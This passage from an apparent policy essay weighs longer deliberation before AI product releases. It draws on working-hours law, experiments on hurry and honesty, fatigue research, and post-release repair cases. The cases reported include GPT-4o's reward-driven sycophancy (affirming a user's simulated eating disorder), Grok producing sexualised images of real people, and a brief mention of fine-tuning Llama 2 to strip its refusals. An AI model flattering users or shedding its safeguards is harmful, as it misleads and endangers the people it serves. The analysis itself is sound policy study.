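Suppose the start-up with the companion chatbot has ten employees and four weeks until launch. If each works 80 hours a week, they work 3,200 hours before launch. A limit of 48 hours a week would reduce that to 1,920. The start-up could delay the launch by nearly three weeks, hire seven more people, or drop 1,280 hours of work.

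If a company shortens working hours but keeps the launch date and has no money to hire, the team has to drop some work. It won't drop the work that prevents crashes, because customers would notice a crash on the first day. An obvious thing to cut is a study of how late-night conversations with the app affect lonely teenagers, because nobody outside the company has asked for it. Shorter hours could therefore mean less deliberation, unless the launch date moves or the law requires the study.

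The loss is smaller if tired people get less done. If an employee achieves no more in 80 hours than in 60, the team does 2,400 hours' worth of work, and a 48-hour limit would delay the launch by one week instead of nearly three. Fatigue may also impair judgment, which would be a better argument for shorter hours than the extra free time.

Four of the cases already described show how rarely hours were the main obstacle.

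| Case | Would shorter hours have helped? | Would a later launch have helped? | Would power to stop the launch have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The data scientist with "no time to think of ethics"** | Perhaps | Probably | Only after someone had noticed a problem |
| **The product that was released on time with a known problem** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **The bank model that lent less to women** | No | No | Yes |
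| **The flattering GPT-4o update** | Probably not | Not without different tests | Yes, if the doubtful testers had used it |

People with the authority to stop a launch still have to notice a problem first, and they are less likely to notice one or question a decision when they are rushed. A researcher told Griffin and colleagues about a healthy internal debate over the company's ethics guidance, but added that "if you are rushed, you will just follow whatever the policy guidance says".

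Jacob Coxon's account of the two companies he worked for also suggests that understanding the risks isn't enough. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, according to Fortune (2026). More time to think might help at OpenAI, but by his description it would change little at Anthropic, where people had already thought about the risks and didn't believe they could stop.

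Very long hours may also do harm by limiting who takes the job. Orosz points out that they exclude many strong candidates with family duties or a long commute. A start-up that works 80 hours a week may therefore have hardly any parents on the team designing a chatbot for teenagers. Reasonable hours would help, though the company could also consult parents.

### People who want to work like this

Many people who work these hours like the work. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, no longer has time for social media but gets a comparable thrill from reading his colleagues' theories on the company's messaging system. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has talked publicly about working 90-hour weeks. Andrew Feldman, who runs the AI chip maker Cerebras, finds it strange to think anyone could build something huge in 38 hours a week, according to InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники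 ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026).

Others do it for the money. Orosz asks his readers whether they would work more than 80 hours a week for one to three years and then leave with $10 million, and he thinks most would. Many founders also believe, though Orosz doubts it, that whoever reaches artificial general intelligence first will dominate the industry, so they want to get there by any means, including having their employees work evenings. A retired engineer told Orosz that her generation worked the same way on the computers of the 1970s because the technology was new and exciting.

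Not everyone chose to work this way, though it would be patronising to tell those who did that they don't know what is good for them. Meta employees told the BBC that the company had "drafted" them onto AI teams, and one said that people who refused had to quit. Cognition's chief executive conceded that the staff of Windsurf, which it had bought, hadn't expected to join a firm with such a culture.

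Employees can also consent only to risks they take themselves. An engineer who agrees to work until 2 a.m. can't accept the resulting risks on behalf of a teenager who will use what she writes.

Some practitioners think delay is the unethical choice. One told Griffin and colleagues that coworkers ask whether it is ethical to keep a model inside the company "when it could be out in the world to save lives". The practitioner called this attitude "protective-defensive", but it is sometimes justified. A team whose model finds tumours earlier than doctors do has good reason to regret every week of unnecessary delay. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot whose effects on users nobody has studied.

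People who hold this view sincerely have already deliberated, at least in private, and decided in favour of speed. A free weekend wouldn't change their minds, but they would have to think again if a colleague who disagreed could delay the launch until they answered her objections.

### Limits on hours and duties on release

The United States has no general limit on how many hours anyone over 16 may work, while Britain and Europe limit the week to 48 hours including overtime, as the BBC notes in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Fails to Deliver a 4-Day Work Week*.

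The European 48-hour limit is an average, so individual weeks can be longer. Britain normally measures it over 17 weeks, which allows 816 hours in total. Workers are also entitled to 11 hours' rest between working days and, usually, one day off a week, so the longest ordinary week is about 78 hours. A British company could therefore have its staff work 78 hours a week for the four weeks before a launch, provided they averaged less than 39 in the other 13. Britain and some EU countries also let individuals agree in writing to exceed the 48-hour average, but 90-hour weeks would still break the rest rules for an ordinary engineer. The limits largely don't apply to senior managers and others who set their own hours.

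US federal law discourages long working hours by making them more expensive rather than by capping them. Employers must pay one and a half times the normal rate after 40 hours a week, but most well-paid professionals are exempt, including many software engineers. AI companies usually pay exempt engineers nothing extra for hours beyond 40. If the overtime rule applied to them, an 80-hour week would cost as much as 100 ordinary hours, a quarter more than hiring two people for 40 hours each. Ending the exemption would give companies a reason to hire more people, though the richest might pay the overtime instead.

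The United States limits hours in some jobs where a tired worker can kill other people, such as flying airliners and driving trucks. A supporter of limits at AI companies could argue that someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model is in a similar position. The comparison is strongest for the people who run and judge the final tests. It is weaker for most of the staff, because a tired driver can crash within seconds, while colleagues usually have a chance to catch an engineer's mistake.

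A limit on working hours protects employees, which is a good reason to have one, but it does much less for users. A company could comply by hiring a second shift and still release on the same day without asking who might get hurt. A legal duty to deliberate before release applies to the product however many hours employees worked, and can require the company to answer that question.

AI is also weakening the link between working hours and speed. Anthropic has said that Claude can work on some tasks for seven hours by itself, and a limit on human working hours wouldn't apply to Claude. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed workers at an American technology company for eight months as they used AI tools. The workers took on more kinds of tasks, worked faster and spread their work over more of the day, partly because they had to keep checking the tools' output. If the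 law limited only people's hours, each person might have more AI output to check in less time.

A legal duty to deliberate before release could make working hours longer. If a company must finish an assessment before a fixed launch date, staff will work late to complete it at the last minute. The safety staff who had a week to test GPT-4o faced roughly that situation. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the assessment before the company announces a date, and by letting the person who signs it postpone the launch without losing their job.

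## Whether hurry and fatigue worsen moral judgement

The case for making companies deliberate before a release assumes that rushed or tired people make worse moral decisions. A rushed or tired team behind the companion chatbot might not notice that its heaviest users are the loneliest. It might notice but misread the trial data and decide that the chatbot is helping them. Or it might know that the chatbot is doing harm and launch anyway because investors are waiting. Extra time might not help equally with all three problems, and the experiments people usually cite are weaker evidence than their fame suggests.

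### The man in the doorway

In December 1970, Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to record a short talk. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after two religious men have walked past him. An assistant told some students they were already late, told others to go right over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man working for the researchers, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

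| What the assistant said | Students | Offered help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A few minutes to spare** | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| **Go right over** | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| **Already late** | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The famous result, in the last row, comes from ten people. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a gap at least as large as the one between the late students and those with time to spare would arise about 4% of the time if hurry made no difference. If one more late student had stopped, that figure would be about 14%, and psychologists wouldn't normally count the gap as a finding. Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* reports a success rate of around 50% for attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The result of an experiment this small is probably less likely to be repeated successfully.

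Of the students preparing to talk about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those preparing to talk about something else, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 40 students, the experiment was too small to distinguish a useful effect from none, so it doesn't prove, as people often claim, that thinking about ethics fails to make anyone behave better.

When the researchers asked afterwards, almost all the hurried students recalled the man as possibly needing help, but several hadn't seen him that way as they passed, so they hadn't realised they had an ethical decision to make. Others arrived looking anxious and seem to have decided not to stop, because the researcher was relying on them to be on time. Darley and Batson put this down to "conflict, rather than callousness". Batson and other colleagues tested that explanation in 1978, again with a small sample, and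 found that hurry reduced helping mainly among students who believed the researcher badly needed them.

An engineer rushing towards a launch is usually in that position too, since her colleagues and customers are counting on her. Moving the launch date would remove the conflict. But the students who had failed to recognise that a man was in trouble didn't need more time to see it once somebody asked them about it. A well-timed question might therefore achieve some of what a delay would, if companies can be made to ask it seriously.

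### Rolling dice against the clock

Experiments on honesty are closer to the case of a team that launches despite knowing about a fault, because participants know the honest answer.

In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) had students roll a die under a cup with a small hole in the top that let only them see the result, and offered them more money for reporting higher numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether any particular student had lied, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a group whose reports average much more than that probably includes some liars. Students who had eight seconds to report averaged 4.38, while those with no time limit averaged 3.42.

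In another version, students rolled three times and only the first roll counted. Those with 20 seconds reported an average of 4.56, and those with unlimited time reported 3.87. Students with unlimited time also lied a little in this version, apparently because seeing a better number on a later roll gave them an excuse to report it.

Each experiment had only 72 usable participants. In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) repeated the single-roll version with 428 people tested in large groups, and then with 297 tested in small groups, as in the original. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a flattering analysis later. Time pressure didn't increase cheating in either repeat. By their calculations, the first results were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one, and the second about ten times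 as likely.

Other experiments have found that hurried people are more honest. Capraro (2016), in *Does the truth come naturally?*, told 1,013 Americans online that they would belong to one of two groups and would have to report which. If they told the truth, they and a stranger got 10 cents each. If they lied, they got 20 cents and the stranger got 9. He asked half of them to answer within five seconds and the rest to think for at least 30 seconds. In the hurried group, 56.7% told the truth, compared with 44.2% in the other group.

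One problem was that the screen showed people their own group number, so those in a rush may have just typed what they saw. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, therefore ran a new version with 1,389 people and showed about half of them the other group's number instead. Among people who saw their own number, 65.5% of the hurried told the truth, compared with 56.8% of the unhurried. Among those who saw the other number, the figures were 72.5% and 69.7%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The time pressure was also weaker than it sounds, since only 8.4% of the hurried group answered within five seconds.

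Capraro thinks people are honest out of habit, because in daily life they mostly deal with the same people repeatedly. When they stop to think, he suggests, some realise they can safely cheat a stranger. Players in his game had to work out which answer paid more, whereas the students with dice knew from the start that it was a six. If he is right, giving a company's staff more time to consider a doubtful release may also help them find ways to justify it.

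### Does it matter who gets hurt?

Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, tried to explain the conflicting results by pooling 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. All the experiments tried to make people rely on intuition, but only 14 used time pressure. When a lie harmed no particular person, only something abstract such as the research budget, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. If 30 people in 100 would lie after deliberating, about 38 would lie when relying on intuition. When the lie harmed a particular person, intuition had no clear effect.

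This would be worrying for AI products, because practitioners rarely meet their users, but the evidence is shaky. Only 16 of the experiments had an identifiable victim, and the difference between those and the experiments with a vague victim fell just short of statistical significance. In a companion analysis of how much people lied, Köbis and colleagues found that journals had published significant results far more readily than non-significant ones. Among the experiments with a vague victim, the most precise one pointed towards honesty, and the average moved towards dishonesty only as Köbis and colleagues added smaller ones.

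Thirty of the 73 experiments also relied on depletion, which mostly means giving people a tiring task first, on the theory that it uses up their self-control. Many laboratories tested that theory together in 2021 and found effects near zero, according to Replication Index, a blog about statistical problems in psychology.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested the explanation directly on 764 people in China, using dice on a phone. Of those with 13 seconds to finish, 27% cheated, compared with 25% of those with no limit. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people cheated more when their lie took money from another participant. The time limit was mild. The hurried group finished in about 10 seconds and the others in about 14, and the two groups reported feeling nearly the same pressure.

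The larger experiments suggest that a few seconds of time pressure has little consistent effect on whether people lie. They don't show that more time makes people act on what they already know to be right. The data scientist whose company wanted a known problem to "look good on paper" needed time to fix it, or the power to insist on a fix, more than time to think.

### Getting the answer wrong

Hurry might also lead well-meaning people to misjudge a problem they have noticed. Psychologists often study this with dilemmas about whether to kill one person to save several. According to one popular theory, people reject the killing intuitively and accept it after slower reasoning, so hurried people should reject it more often. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled the experiments and found no significant overall effect, even for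 the dilemmas supposed to suit the theory best. An effect wouldn't have shown that hurry makes moral judgement worse, because philosophers don't agree on the right answer to these dilemmas.

The case for extra time is much stronger for ordinary mistakes. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people tend to make more mistakes when they speed up on a difficult task, and much of the work behind a release decision is open to such mistakes. For example, whether a companion chatbot is making teenagers lonelier is a factual question, and an analyst with another two weeks could look for a comparison group or check whether the loneliest users had dropped out of the trial. The biologists who raced to publish protein structures did worse work because they skipped checks, even if they were no less ethical than before.

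The evidence that extra time helps is strongest when someone has already asked the right question and needs to find the answer. Support for the idea that it also helps people notice the question comes only from one small, striking experiment and an equally small follow-up.

### Shells, interns and sleep

Fatigue is a different problem from a short deadline, since someone can be exhausted with months to go. AEI's *When Human Fatigue Becomes AI’s Weakest Link* (2025), a post from a free-market think tank, argues that AI founders who demand 70 or 80 hours a week end up with mistakes. It cites the Stanford economist John Pencavel as showing that working more than 55 or 60 hours a week reduces total output because people spend time fixing errors.

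Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers, mostly women, from the First World War. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 a week and then more slowly, so that people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. This makes it more plausible that a software team achieves about as much in 60 hours as in 80. But making shells is repetitive physical work, and Pencavel measured how much the workers produced, not how well they made decisions.

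Hospitals provide better evidence on mistakes. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published a randomised trial of two work schedules for junior doctors in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The traditional schedule regularly included shifts of 24 hours or more. The other removed those shifts and cut the working week by roughly 20 hours. Doctors on the traditional schedule made 36% more serious errors overall and more than five times as many serious diagnostic errors. Diagnosis is the part of a doctor's job most like working out what a product is doing to its users. The observers who recorded the errors knew which schedule each doctor was on, which may have influenced them, but the difference is large.

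Two much larger American trials later compared strict limits on shift length with looser rules, but neither found that the looser rules led to meaningfully more deaths. One, published in 2016, covered 117 surgical training programmes, and the other, published in 2019, covered 63 in internal medicine. Opponents of limits on hours can fairly cite these results. But both groups of doctors in each trial had the same cap of 80 hours a week on average, so the trials tested how doctors arrange their hours more than how many they work. Death rates are also a crude measure of a tired doctor's mistakes, because nurses and senior doctors catch many of them.

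In Landrigan's later trial, published in 2020, six children's intensive care units removed their 24-hour shifts, and the junior doctors made about 50% more serious errors than before. The change had left each doctor with more patients, and when the researchers adjusted for that, the increase disappeared. An AI start-up that cut its working week without delaying its launch or hiring more staff could likewise expect more errors.

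Lack of sleep may impair people's ability to notice a moral issue more than their ability to reason about it. In 2010 Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 papers on people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Lapses of simple attention increased most, while accuracy on reasoning tests hardly changed. In 2015 Christopher Barnes, Brian Gunia and David Wagner reported a laboratory study of 90 people, in which those short of sleep were less likely to see a moral issue in a scenario, and a diary study of 127, in which people reported less moral awareness after a bad night. The result is plausible, but both samples are small, and findings about dishonesty have often failed to hold up in larger studies.

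### From eight seconds to eight months

In the single-roll dice experiment, students with no time limit took about ten seconds. The staff who tested GPT-4o had a week, far longer than even these unhurried students took. Legislators cannot learn from any of the laboratory studies whether four weeks of deliberation would be better than one.

The people in these experiments also decided alone, with small sums at stake, among strangers they would never meet again, whereas companies decide in groups, over months, and their staff have careers to protect. A group may do better, because a rested colleague can catch what a tired one missed, or worse, if everyone is working towards the same date and assumes somebody else has checked.

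Results from hospital studies apply better to the final days before a launch, when people work very long shifts on tasks with right and wrong answers, than to the months before. A doctor who gives the wrong dose may find out within the hour, whereas the designer of a chatbot may find out much later, or never, what it did to a user. That makes it harder for the designer to correct mistakes she made while tired, and for researchers to count them.

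A company could cheaply test whether more time improves its own staff's judgement. It could give reviewers the plans for an invented product with a hidden harmful feature, such as a chatbot that messages teenagers whenever they stop replying. Half the reviewers would get an hour and half would get two days, and some in each group would also be asked directly who the product might hurt. If the question helped people spot the feature as much as the extra time did, a law requiring companies to ask it might do more good than one that only required them to wait.

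## Whether faults can be repaired after release

Even rested reviewers with plenty of time will miss some faults, so every company has to repair products after release. Supporters of early release go further and let repair replace much of the review. That works if staff notice a fault quickly, can correct it, and the fault does little harm in the meantime. In the waiting formula, these three things decide the size of H, the harm a fault does before correction. Roughly,

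H = harm per day × (days to notice + days to correct)

Suppose a fault does 1 unit of harm a day. If staff need three days to notice it and two to correct it, the total harm is 5 units. If they need two years to notice it, the total is 732, and correcting it instantly would prevent only 2 of those units. Patching software overnight therefore prevents a much larger share of the harm from faults that are noticed quickly than from faults that go unnoticed for years.

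### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, combined several changes that staff had tested separately. They included better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked like an improvement, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably trained the model to agree. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

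About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of one user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them.

OpenAI trusted the good test results and user ratings over its uneasy expert testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Nobody had told those testers to look for flattery, and some of them worried more about the model's tone and style.

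The repair went well by the three tests. Staff noticed the fault within three days, partly because flattery shows up in a single answer and millions of people could compare it with the previous week's answers. They corrected it in about two more days because OpenAI still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers. Nobody has measured the harm done in the meantime. Most users probably just found the flattery irritating, but a software update couldn't undo the consequences for anyone who quit a job or stopped taking medicine because ChatGPT encouraged them to.

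The old version may not have been safe either. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide two weeks before the update, and in their lawsuit his parents blame the GPT-4o he had been using for months. OpenAI denies responsibility. Users are good at spotting a sudden change, but a fault that a product has always had is harder to notice because they have nothing to compare it with.

Longer deliberation could probably have caught the flattery, since OpenAI already had most of the information it needed. Its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). The company was also researching emotional reliance, though it hadn't made that work part of its pre-launch checks. An hour spent asking which rules in the Model Spec had no test would have shown that the rule against sycophancy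 had none. Somebody might also have asked what kind of answer gets a thumbs up from someone about to do something rash. It's much less likely that anyone would have predicted how the separate changes would combine.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI hasn't said how often that happens. If testers' doubts are right only one time in ten, holding back every doubtful update for a week means ten weeks of delay in total to prevent one weekend with a faulty update. That may still be worthwhile, since the fault would reach a product with 500 million users.

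Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well and users like the product. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions first, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour, which suggests that the promise had some effect.

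### Grok and the undressed photographs

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok did more obvious damage, and its maker took much longer to limit it. The company, then called xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave all users image editing in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). On X, Musk's social network, anyone could ask Grok to remove a stranger's clothes in a photograph or put her in a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

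In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the overall rate at about 190 a minute. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, 101 of which were sexualised images of children. It counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, so some of the 3 million may have been innocent.

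People noticed almost at once. By 3 January Grok's account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot runs that account, so the post doesn't prove that anyone at the company had decided anything. On 8 January X limited image-making to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. In mid-January it said that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. On 15 January users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The new limits also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website.

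X could have switched the feature off on 3 January. If Grok made images at an even rate over those nine days, that would have prevented about 2.4 million images, 1 to 1.6 million of them sexualised. But a company may not want to repair a fault even when it can do so within minutes, and X had a reason to leave the feature on. On 6 January its head of product announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images.

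The later repairs were incomplete as well. In June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would make sexualised images even when users said the people in them hadn't consented. The company behind Grok told AsiaOne that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", and it has sued some of those users.

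This was foreseeable without a long review, since apps that undress women in photographs had existed for years. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports covered Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users, so that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If so, more time to think would not have changed the company's decision. Preventing the release would have required a rule against the feature or an outsider with the power to refuse it.

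Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, but most other governments were slow:

- Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October it was still gathering evidence, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can't investigate the separate Grok service for making illegal images, because the law doesn't cover it, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.
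- Canada's privacy commissioner reached a preliminary finding that the company hadn't built in proper safeguards from the start, and saw no evidence yet that the new ones worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).
- The European Commission hadn't decided its own case by early December.
- Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November.

SpaceX told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, InternetUA reports. Even if all of that concerned Grok, it would come to less than $180 for each sexualised image. The EU's new ban, in force since 2 December, may do more to prevent a repeat. It forbids selling a system without reasonable measures to stop people making such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*), so a company must have those measures in place before release.

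Even a perfect fix couldn't have helped the people already in the pictures. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote about hers, but deleting a post doesn't delete the copies that strangers have saved. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, search engines still listed entries from sites that no longer existed. Victims also have to find and report the images themselves. American and British rules now require such images to be removed within 48 hours, which should limit their spread, although anyone can copy an image in seconds.

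### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI and X could at least change their products, because the models ran on company servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer can take down the download page but can't change or delete copies that people have already downloaded. After the GPT-4o episode, Paul Roetzer said that with an open model "you can't roll these things back", as quoted by the Marketing AI Institute.

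In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that the data set used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, contained images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that websites stop distributing versions of the model without safeguards. Runway, which had published the model, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. By then people had been downloading it for nearly two years, and copies remained easy to find.

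A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to exploit the fault won't. Safeguards don't solve the problem, because users can remove them. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 training one of Meta's Llama 2 models to stop refusing harmful requests.

Downloadable models also have advantages. Outsiders can look for faults without the developer's permission, users can make repairs themselves, and nobody can take away a model that people depend on. For a weak model, these advantages probably matter more than the inability to recall it. If a model could help with a serious attack, the developer has to do all the necessary checking before releasing it. A sensible compromise is to host the model for some months, correct the faults users find, and then publish the weights.

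### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a better example than either chatbot of how faults can be corrected after release, even though its cars can kill people. It began with staff behind the wheel, then removed them, and gradually added cities and types of road. When something goes wrong on one type of road, the company can stop driving there and continue elsewhere.

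California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

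Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. The company found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is Waymo's own analysis, but the company publishes crash data that outsiders can check, and federal rules require it to report crashes. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might have had about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a firm comparison of fatal crashes.

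Not every repair comes quickly. By the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one for a fault that had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses after the company updated their software.

Correction after release is more credible for driverless cars mainly because outsiders can see the faults and officials can act on them. A crash has a known time and place, often has a police report, and can be compared with decades of records on human drivers. Nobody keeps such records on what chatbots tell lonely people. California could also order the cars off the freeways without first winning a lawsuit, while Ofcom was still investigating X nine months after opening its case.

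### Harms that take months

Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, and both children and adults turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Many of these users may be better off. But if a user slowly becomes dependent, the company may not notice, because her daily visits and high ratings make her look like a satisfied customer.

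In a 2025 experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers didn't control how much each person used it, so the loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

A longer experiment before release could find some of these harms. Suppose the start-up with the companion chatbot recruits teenagers, gives the chatbot to a random half, and compares the two groups after three months. By the usual formula for the size of a trial, it would need the following numbers for an 80% chance of detecting each effect:

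| Effect of the chatbot | Teenagers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| **Average loneliness rises by a quarter of a standard deviation** | About 250 |
| **6% drop their friends, instead of 5%** | About 8,100 |
| **5.1% drop their friends, instead of 5%** | About 750,000 |

A start-up could afford the first trial, and a large company could afford the second. Nobody will run the third before a release, although with 10 million users the effect it looks for would mean 10,000 more teenagers without friends. A company can detect that effect only once the product is in use on a large scale, and only if it keeps a comparison group. It could do so by letting a random half of the people who sign up start at once and the others three months later.

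Frequent updates make all this harder. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a three-month study might describe a version that has already been replaced. Deliberation can partly make up for this, because people can suspect a slow harm before they can measure it. The start-up's team can see without a trial why a chatbot that messages a teenager whenever she falls silent might be harder for her to stop using.

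Correcting a harm that develops slowly can also hurt people. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and some users reacted as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Regulators don't act quickly on such harms. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole" effect of a feed that teenagers had been using for years.

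### Which products can a company release early?

| Product | How soon would someone notice a fault? | Could the company undo it? | Is early release defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted writing assistant** | Within days | Mostly | Yes |
| **New personality for a hosted chatbot** | Within days if the change is sudden | Mostly | Yes, to a small group first |
| **Driverless taxi** | At once, if it crashes | The software, but not an injury | Only in stages, with public crash data and an official who can stop it |
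| **Editor for photographs of real people** | Within days | The tool, but not the images | No, it needs tested safeguards first |
| **Companion chatbot for teenagers** | After months or years | The software, but not always the attachment | No, it needs a trial of several months first |
| **Downloadable model that could help with serious attacks** | Perhaps only after an attack | No | No |

One product can belong in several rows. ChatGPT is a writing assistant for one person and a companion for another, and Grok could have gone on answering questions on X without editing anyone's photographs. It therefore makes more sense to judge features separately and hold back only those whose faults would be slow to appear or impossible to undo. It also matters who gets hurt. Someone who tries an unfinished writing assistant has accepted some risk, but the women in Grok's pictures hadn't accepted any,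 and many may never have used it.

A company can make early release easier to defend by keeping the previous version ready to restore, measuring the harm it fears as well as user satisfaction, and giving a named employee the authority to switch off a feature without asking the people who profit from it. At X, where everyone could see the fault by 3 January, the first two precautions might not have helped much without that authority.

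## Whether required reviews produce thought or paperwork

A company that doesn't want to take precautions could meet a legal duty to deliberate by filling in a form. Supporters of the duty hope that a well-written law would prevent this. Legislators and institutions have already required people to stop and think before doing AI research, building railways, operating on patients, screening job applicants or buying handguns. Some of these rules changed what people did, others mostly produced documents, and some did neither.

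### Ethics before funding at Stanford

The closest case to a duty to deliberate before release comes from Stanford University. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review, which required AI researchers to go through an ethics panel before they could receive money from one of its funding programmes. Most AI projects never had a review of this kind, because ordinary university ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and US rules bar them from considering the research's long-range effects.

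Applicants wrote a page or more about the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They also had to say how their design would reduce those risks. The organisers stressed this because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. At least two professors, usually from different fields, read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then either passed the proposal with comments or asked for a reply, and the university held back the money until the process was complete.

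The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for replies from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether software designed to keep students engaged would focus on students who were likely to stay anyway. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

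Of the researchers with small grants who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. But when interviewers asked 16 grantees what had changed, only four could name something concrete. One of them was thinking of reorganising the whole project around privacy. Six others said it was too early in their research to tell. Another said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

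For 26 of the 35 small proposals, the panel raised risks that the applicants hadn't mentioned. Knowing that someone would read the statement also helped. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The researchers were describing their own behaviour, Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, and a few people had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of the review. The researchers also did not expect to lose customers to a rival while they wrote a reply.

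### Ethics after the research is finished

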